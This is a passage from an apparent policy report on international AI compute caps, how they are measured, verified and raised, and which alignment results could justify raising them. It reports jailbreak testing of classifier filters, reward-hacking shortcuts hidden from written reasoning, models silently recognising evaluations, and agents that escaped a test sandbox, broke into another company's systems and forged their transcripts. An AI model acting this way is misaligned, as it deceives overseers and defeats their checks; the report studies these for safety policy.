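A milestone rule can hold back a developer that has already solved alignment for its own models. Before the milestone is reached, however, neither the developer nor the regulator can reliably tell whether it has succeeded. This objection to the rule is strongest when one company has unusually good evidence, perhaps because its model is narrow. The company could publish its methods to help the field reach the milestone, but that might mean giving away valuable secrets.

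Waiting also delays the benefits of safe AI for everyone else. Carlsmith compares these losses with the gain in safety, using an annual death rate of about 0.75% and a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks reductions of that size are easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades, and warns against very high absolute standards such as formal proof or near-complete consensus. A field-wide milestone is especially likely to set such a standard, because it has to satisfy people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

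A second difficulty is that no company is responsible for reaching the milestone. Anthropic's experience suggests that responsibility matters. The company says its old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, because it needed them to meet its own deployment standard. With a field-wide milestone, each company can blame the others for slow progress. The economic models help explain why firms might wait, but not who would do the research in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, and Gan's main results hold each lab's safety spending constant.

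Even when researchers reach the milestone, some developers may ignore the result because the published method needs scarce expertise or makes training more expensive. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but says it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. If the cap rose for everyone as soon as one laboratory had a working method, the others could train larger models without using it.

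### A milestone followed by individual approval

The main reply is to judge both the field and each developer. Once the field reached the milestone, a new tier of compute would open, for example from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, but each developer would still have to qualify before training a model in that tier. The table applies this design to the ten applicants from earlier, with a milestone that requires a test that misses no more than 1% of dangerous models. It shows the chance that at least one dangerous model goes ahead above the old cap, assuming everyone obeys the rules.

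| Rule | While the best test misses 40% | Once a test misses only 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case licensing | 64% | 2% |
| Milestone alone | 0% | 100% |
| Milestone, then individual approval | 0% | 2% |

Once the better test exists, the milestone alone does worst, because nobody has to pass the test. The two-step design then gives the same result as licensing, so its entire advantage comes from the period before the test improves. Its drawback comes from the same period, when the eight safe applicants have to wait along with the two dangerous ones. That wait seems reasonable if the research takes a few years, but it never ends if the research never succeeds.

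Carlsmith and Anthropic both support something like the second step, though neither proposes a field-wide milestone. Carlsmith would apply safety standards again at each new level of development, rather than rely on a single pause after which everyone treats the problem as solved. Within a country, a neutral third party would have to approve each developer's safety case. Anthropic likewise recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues requires approval for individual training runs below its cap, and governments could extend that procedure to a higher tier.

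Approving developers individually gives them a reason to adopt published safety methods, which largely addresses the worry that they would ignore them. It gives them less reason to develop those methods, since a company can still wait for someone else to do the research.

Judging each developer also creates a problem between rival countries, because a safety case may contain a company's most valuable secrets. Carlsmith thinks a national regulator could protect them, but expects the United States to assume that an international body with Chinese staff would leak them. A milestone based on published research would need much less secret information, so an international body could certify it while each government approved its own developers. But a government might then be lenient with its own companies to help them get ahead. For this reason, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards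 of evidence, though rivals would still need a way to check that the other side was applying them. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation or more neutral assessors might help, but offers no worked-out solution.

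## How the compute cap is measured, checked and raised

An agreement needs a way to measure how much compute training each model takes and to catch anyone who exceeds the cap, whether a higher tier of compute opens for everyone or only for approved developers.

### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, developers estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about four more to compute how that parameter should change.

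Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer who wants a model with 70 billion parameters can therefore train it on

10^24 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^12 tokens,

or about 2.4 trillion. The developer could instead train a model a tenth of that size on 24 trillion tokens, since only the product counts. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula takes just the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues cite.

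A legal definition also has to account for numerical precision, because chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If a treaty converted everything into 16-bit operations, a developer using 8-bit numbers could do twice as many operations under the same cap. Scher and colleagues would count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

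They also treat any process that adjusts a model's parameters as training. This includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to succeed at the tasks it attempted. The simple formula works poorly here because a model may generate many long attempts for each adjustment. Post-training of this kind can also make a low compute total misleading. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

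The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the compute for each training run but does not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. A developer could post-train one model ten times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, staying below the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in every run but using nearly 10^24 FLOP in total. Inspectors have to approve each run and could refuse, but a limit on the model's cumulative compute would prevent this more simply.

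Developers can also benefit from compute that the count leaves out. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it imitated for 3% of the training compute. The larger model's training does not count towards the smaller one's total, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave dozens of larger models available to imitate. The count also excludes the compute one model uses to write synthetic training text for another, however much that is, because the writing changes no parameters and so falls outside the definition of training.

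A training cap also does not limit the compute that a finished model uses. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) says governments might also have to monitor the running of models if longer reasoning made the models dangerous. If such reasoning took a great deal of compute, though, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

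### How better methods erode a fixed cap

If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in five years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today (10^24 × 3^5). A developer could make that gain without breaking the law.

Nobody knows the true rate very well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold gain each year (95% confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3). More recent estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute, and found annual gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable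 because there were so few models to compare. Ho's best guess is also tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. That guess includes gains from post-training, which the published estimates mostly leave out.

The highest of these central estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had reached. This measure is useful for a cap because developers under one would be trying to catch up with existing models. But catching up is easier when stronger models can supply the training data. Once developers had matched the best models that predated the cap, they would have no stronger models to train on, and progress would probably slow.

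A fixed cap might also erode more slowly than past trends suggest, because some algorithmic improvements help much more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Much apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from using a few old ideas with more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, capabilities stagnate when training compute stops growing, although the paper adds that researchers facing a long limit might get better at using small training runs.

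Ho thinks this effect is important but doubts that it explains everything. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to 10^23 FLOP extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. In the year before Ho wrote, models also improved without much growth in training compute, which Ho attributes mainly to better data. A fixed cap therefore can't be relied on to keep capabilities at the same level.

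The cap that would keep permitted capability constant depends heavily on the rate, as the last column of the table shows for a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Estimate | Annual gain in training efficiency | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 today | Cap needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2-fold | 5.7 years | 9 × 10^22 |
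| 2024 estimate from 231 models | 2.7-fold | 4.7 years | 5 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 years | 10^21 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 5 × 10^18 |

The falling price of AI is a separate trend. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at thirteenfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. These figures describe the cost of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that *The Price of Progress* adjusted for both and found a fall of about threefold a year. Even the adjusted figure does not measure training efficiency. In the earlier example, the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about a tenth as much to run per token as the 70-billion-parameter one, but both take 10^24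 FLOP to train.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

Some plans would lower the cap as training methods improve. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly using a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched an older model's scores with less compute, the panel would lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not trust such tests to show that a model is safe, because the tests can miss unknown dangers, but they consider measuring efficiency simpler. They would still add a large safety margin.

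Thresholds may also need to change quickly, because a single invention can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This power would mostly help to tighten the cap, since waiting to loosen it would rarely be a security risk.

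Lowering the cap works only while inspectors can find the computers that could be used to break it. Scher and colleagues would leave a cluster of 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If training became three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink by the same factor, to less than one H100 after three years. If training became ten times as efficient each year, the cap would fall within two years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which their agreement requires no monitoring. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

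For this reason, Barnett expects governments would have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on training methods that greatly reduce the compute needed, methods for training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify the work as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled work could continue under monitoring. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

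Restricting research is probably the weakest part of the scheme. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop a new approach to AI and easily escape notice. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Research restrictions can make a cap lose its effect more slowly, but the parties would still need a way to lower the cap.

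### What inspectors can check now

Inspectors would have to check what known data centres are doing and make sure that nobody is running a large one in secret. New chips are the easiest to track. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Monitoring China's own emerging supply chain would also be feasible.

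Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Enforcing their own limit of 16 would therefore depend heavily on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers.

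The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a country using only the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

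That might be enough for Plan A but too little to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a country owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s and hid 1.5% of them, or 150,000. If it could run the hidden chips together as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for small clusters, the chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about two hours. Scher and colleagues are right to stress the number of hidden chips, since even a small share of a very large stock can train a large model.

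Inspectors could immediately start confirming where chips are in known data centres, provided that governments grant access, according to Scher and colleagues' *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). To check what the chips are doing, the paper suggests tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared tasks to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would let a company serve its customers but not train a large model.

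Occasional inspections would not be enough. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists a data centre in Memphis with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. On the same assumptions as before, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes. A real training run would not use the whole site so smoothly, but an operator could still exceed the cap between monthly inspections. Scher and colleagues would therefore require continuous on-site monitoring, and would make operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine.

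Better hardware could eventually replace much of this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes mechanisms that could report how much compute a task used, and even which data and training techniques it involved, without exposing company secrets. Today's chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners evade such controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop robust versions, and think governments could fit them to existing chips in another one or two years. Plan A predicts that the technology it needs will be ready in one to two years. The US think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would be a good way to test these estimates.

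Two other gaps are harder to close with better chips. Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Developers may learn to train one large model across many small, legal clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the unusual data traffic that such training would produce, but thinks a competent adversary might disguise it.

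### Better checking as a milestone

Progress in compliance verification could itself be a milestone. For instance, the parties might build a test data centre where a team of experts attempts 100 secret training runs, and agree that inspectors must detect at least 99 of them within a day. This would be much easier to assess than progress in alignment, because people can stage violations and count how many the inspectors catch. The result would depend on how hard the experts tried, so each government should choose the team that tests its rival's data centres.

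If the parties set a low cap partly to allow for cheating, better monitoring could justify raising it. Suppose models became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and an operator could use 100 times its declared compute without inspectors noticing. The cap would have to be 10^24 FLOP to keep every run below the dangerous level. If better monitoring reduced that factor to three, a cap of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP would give the same protection. Governments also fitted the 1963 nuclear test ban to what they could detect, leaving out underground explosions.

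The calculation requires an estimate of the compute level at which danger begins, which nobody has yet. It also doesn't account for secret data centres, because a government that builds one is ignoring the cap whatever its level. Finding more hidden chips would reduce the risk from such sites and might make rivals more willing to agree to a higher cap.

A higher cap may also make the inspectors' job harder, since they would have to monitor the use of any dangerous models it allowed. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would need to watch small clusters as well. A verification milestone should test the checks needed at the new cap, which may be very different from those that worked at the old one.

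### Raising the cap

Finke envisages a series of gradual increases but does not say how large they should be. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the cap equals about 17 months of growth, and a threefold increase about eight. Smaller increases give testers more chances to notice a problem before the cap rises again, but each increase needs approval, which a single government may be able to block.

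The parties should also account for algorithmic progress since they last set the cap. If they want to multiply the effective compute of the largest permitted model by s, and training has become g times as efficient, then

new cap = old cap × s ÷ g.

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and researchers reach the milestone after three years in which training efficiency tripled each year, so g is 27. To allow ten times as much effective compute as the original cap did, the parties would have to lower the cap by almost two-thirds, to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Raising it to 10^25 FLOP would allow 270 times as much effective compute as the original cap did.

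This correction depends on a good estimate of g. Over the same three years, the new cap would be about 9 × 10^23 if the annual gain were 2.2-fold, and 10^22 if it were tenfold. Governments could narrow the range by testing the models that developers train under the cap. Some uncertainty would remain, because methods that make little difference at the old cap may be much more useful at the new one. When the Transformer was compared with the LSTM, using 30 times as much compute made the Transformer's advantage about four times as large, so the amount of LSTM compute needed to match it rose about 120-fold. This is a good reason to keep increases in the cap small.

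There should also be a minimum wait between increases, though Scher and colleagues do not set one. Training would take up little of the wait, since 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day. Testing usually takes much longer, so it would make sense to start the wait when independent testers receive the first models trained under the new cap. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing, based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far. That figure is about keeping ahead of a rival outside the agreement, so it is a poor guide to how long testing would take.

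Plan A limits capability instead of setting a fixed cap on compute. The United States and China would raise the limit together, at the same rate, until AI reached the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would then hold it there for up to about ten years while they worked on alignment and other problems. Plan A advises against waiting much longer, because the agreement might collapse and better technology would make secret projects easier.

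If tests at a new level went badly, the parties could lower the cap again and prevent further training, but they could not reliably get rid of models already trained. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that a country might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy. The parties could reduce this problem by keeping new models in guarded data centres until testing was complete. Plan A does this for its most capable systems, with network connections so slow that stealing the weights through them would take decades.

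Stockpiled chips and ideas could also cause a sudden jump in capability. While the cap holds, developers can use additional chips to train more models and run more experiments, but not to train a larger model. If the agreement collapses or the parties raise the cap too far at once, developers can use all of those chips for much larger training runs and apply any methods they discovered but were not allowed to use.

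Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how serious this could become under Plan A, which holds back new algorithms from about 2030 but lets the supply of chips grow. The world's compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If so, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These numbers depend on an uncertain speed-up factor, but even a much smaller effect would leave governments far less time to respond.

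The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues could limit this stockpile by holding annual chip production to replacements and modest growth. Forethought suggests going further by freezing the supply of chips and allowing slow improvements in software. It argues that governments could bring more chips online later if software progress proved too risky, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. Forethought concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily, and that capability gained through extra compute is probably safer, partly because the reasoning of such models is easier to read.

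Forethought's argument about keeping options open is less convincing for software than for chips. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can shut down a data centre, at enormous cost, but they cannot make researchers forget an efficient training method. If governments let chips or better algorithms accumulate during a halt, they should make the first increase in the cap small and measure its effects before agreeing to another.

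## What could count as a milestone in alignment science

Some result has to justify even a small first increase in the cap. Finke lists four qualities that a relaxation condition should have, and two matter most here. The condition should track the real danger, even when companies try to meet its wording without reducing that danger, and it should be obvious when the field has met it. These aims often conflict. "AI is now safe to develop" tracks the danger perfectly, but nobody could check whether it was true. A condition that testers fail to break a system in 3,000 hours is easy to check, but meeting it may be only weak evidence that the system is safe.

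Six kinds of scientific result could plausibly count as milestones. A period without AI incidents is a weaker substitute. Finke discusses several of these candidates and considers none of them sufficient by itself.

### Mathematical guarantees

The most ambitious candidate is a proof that an AI system is safe. In the 2023 agenda outlined earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro propose using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to extract the model's algorithm, which researchers would then prove safe. The proof might rule out some kind of harmful output or put an upper limit on its probability.

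*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a wider family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification. The proof holds only within the mathematical model. An AI that runs a waterworks might provably keep chlorine at a safe level as long as every pump behaves as modeled, and still poison people when a pump fails in a way the model doesn't include.

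Finke suggests that a milestone could require every step, from extraction to proof, for a class of AI systems that would provide a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Otherwise, a developer could meet the milestone with a toy system.

The field is a long way from such a proof. The first step requires a nearly complete account of how a network works, which researchers have found very hard to get. Finke reports that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. Automated theorem provers may make the proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to decide what to prove. A rule that a model never prints a certain password is easy to state mathematically, but a rule that it never helps anyone make a weapon is much harder to state, because the same chemistry can be useful to a terrorist and to a farmer.

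A valid proof could justify very little. Suppose a developer proves that the chance of a harmful answer is at most one in a million. If the model gives a billion answers a day, the proof still allows an average of 1,000 harmful ones a day. A developer might also define harm narrowly because that is the only definition for which it can produce a proof. But once rival governments had agreed on a specification, they would have little left to argue about, since each could check the proof on its own computers.

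### A full account of a model's features

A model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations, produce numbers called activations. Finke describes an agenda that Chris Olah and others developed at Anthropic for breaking these activations down into features that each represent one concept. The corresponding milestone would be to explain the outputs of a model above a set level of capability using a complete set of features that people can understand. An incomplete set would be much less reassuring, because the missing features might include a concealed goal.

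Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand models but has now largely turned to other work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team now favours research that could help with safety within six to 18 months. Smith and seven teammates reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025.

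Neither team has shown that a complete account is impossible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* comes closer to that view, arguing that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to understand. Researchers could perhaps have AI systems search a much longer explanation for signs of danger, but they would then have to trust those systems.

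Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is far more hopeful. Many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make individual neurons almost impossible to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model. In a version with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, but offers the general claim only as a working hypothesis.

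Replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's work but points out that outsiders cannot tell whether its methods apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs. The reply also summarises another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%.

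These results make the goal look closer, but averages are a poor basis for this milestone. If researchers understood 90% of a model's ten million neurons, they would still not understand a million of them. An activation that matters only when the model detects an opportunity to deceive its developers would also have almost no effect on the average error on ordinary text.

Sparse autoencoders, an older method, show how a good score can hide a poor explanation. These tools translate a model's activations into a list of features and back. Researchers often judged them by how well the model could still predict text when it used the translated activations instead of the originals. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the usual way of reporting this made small losses look harmless. Bushnaq estimated that inserting just one of the best autoencoders usually made a model perform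 like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers who claimed to have explained a 10^24 FLOP model in this way might have explained something closer to a 10^22 FLOP model. That estimate is two years old, but a similarly poor explanation could still satisfy a treaty that required "95% of performance explained".

### Resistance to attack within a fixed budget

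Companies already pay outsiders to try to trick their models into giving forbidden help, and a treaty could turn such a test into a milestone. Finke suggests requiring a model above a certain capability level to produce no harmful output while well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time. The idea comes from an experiment at Anthropic, which Finke mistakenly attributes to Zou and colleagues. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two filters to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer as the model generated it and could stop it at any point.

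Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the system, of whom about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

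A government could easily have accepted this as a pass, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A model that refuses almost everything could meet a condition based only on attack resistance, so the milestone would also need a limit on refusals. Sharma and colleagues later built filters that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked over 95% of a set of unfamiliar attacks. But that test was automated, and the paid testers had not attacked the improved version.

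The scoring was another weak point. The most successful testers mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded dangerous questions as innocent ones, and others got the model to write very long answers that gained points for their length. One report looked like a complete success until Anthropic found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter raised an alarm. Scoring can also be too strict. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, counts a universal jailbreak only if the tester gets detailed answers to all ten questions. A tester who got nine would have failed, though nine might be enough to do harm.

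Sharma and colleagues try to estimate how much the filters would hinder a real attacker. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long technical process. For ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They stress that this is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the filters' effect, because a trick that works for one step may well work for the next.

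The outcome also depended on who was attacking. When Anthropic opened a challenge with eight levels to the public, someone passed them all within six days, according to The Decoder. By then, participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, but attackers spent a similar number of hours on each and succeeded only in the public one.

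A fixed budget is also small compared with real use, as Finke points out. Suppose a million people each use a model for one minute a day, and one in a thousand of them is trying to break it. Together, the attackers would pass 3,000 hours in six months.

Even so, developers are closest to meeting this candidate milestone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer system, no attack got answers to all eight target questions with detail comparable to an undefended model's. British and American government testers also attacked versions of the system.

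The main problem with this kind of test is that it measures protection against misuse by people, which has little to do with alignment. Filters block dangerous answers whether or not the model has good goals. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filters, and a badly aligned AI agent could do great damage without answering a forbidden question.

### Finding goals planted in test models

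A reliable way to detect hidden goals would address alignment much more directly. To test a method, one group trains a model to secretly pursue a goal, and another group tries to identify the goal without being told what it is. The first group knows the answer, so anyone can count how often the second group finds it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed.

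That result is encouraging for investigators with full access, but four attempts at a single goal cannot show that a method misses at most 1% of dangerous models. In the earlier example, licensing and the two-step rule began to work well at that miss rate.

Researchers have since begun to give the investigation to AI agents, which can examine many more models than people can. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this purpose, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

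Agents with this tool did better than agents without it in an automated test that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. They sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data, which is useful because a foreign inspector might never get access to it. Beating other tools is still a long way from near-perfect detection. The tool's training does not directly require its descriptions to be faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that such tools now support the monitors Anthropic uses in practice, but are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

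The same tool revealed a problem for nearly every test on this list. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Investigators who see only the model's answers may have no way to tell that it has recognised the test, but reading its activations gives them some chance.

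A developer could pass a planted-goal test by choosing goals that its own tools find easily. It would be fairest for a rival to plant them, as with the staged violations for inspectors. The test should also include ordinary models with no planted goal, because otherwise a method that flagged every model would pass.

A harder problem is that planted goals may not resemble real ones. A goal that researchers insert in a short burst of training might leave much clearer traces than one that emerges gradually over months, and success with today's models might not carry over to stronger ones. Researchers could partly address the first worry by creating conditions in which bad goals tend to develop by themselves, but they would then lose the great advantage of planting goals, which is being certain what goal the model has.

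### Written reasoning that people can trust

Reasoning models write out their working, which gives people an easy way to look for bad intentions. A milestone based on this would require developers to show that a model's written reasoning reveals the real causes of its behaviour, at least whenever it is doing something harmful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that models do not always meet this standard.

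Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a good example of how developers could appear to meet a milestone. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its released models, in which the model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a high score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.

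Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But according to the full result, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

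Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that scored the model no longer had access to its reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on its reasoning very probably caused the change. The exact figures come from one small run and might differ for a larger model. The direction of the change matters more for a milestone, because a company could produce the same improvement on purpose or without noticing. Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

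An incident at OpenAI shows both the value and limits of reading a model's reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test there escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the monitoring was not running at the time.

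Afterwards, the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days on site, working from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries. All were minor, but METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed. A milestone based on written reasoning would therefore also need logs that the model cannot alter.

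The field seems to be getting further from this milestone as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer could pass the test with one model and fail it with the next, so trustworthy reasoning is more useful as a condition for keeping a higher cap than as a one-time reason for raising the cap.

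### A list of open problems

Governments could agree on a list of scientific questions, instead of a test for models, and raise the cap when researchers have answered them. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. A council of experts would judge the solutions. Finke thinks governments might accept a council's verdict on specific questions more easily than its overall estimate of the risk from AI, on which they may have their own views.

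Nobody has written a list of alignment milestones for deciding when to lift a limit on training compute, and developers have hardly begun to set comparable goals for themselves. Cheng points out that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals had no goal for alignment.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to measure the training pressures behind each change, which have mostly been debated with qualitative arguments. Drawing on this work, a problem on the list might ask researchers to predict, before a training run begins, which undesirable traits will spread and by how much. To count as a solution, a theory would have to predict correctly for runs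 at companies that had no part in developing it.

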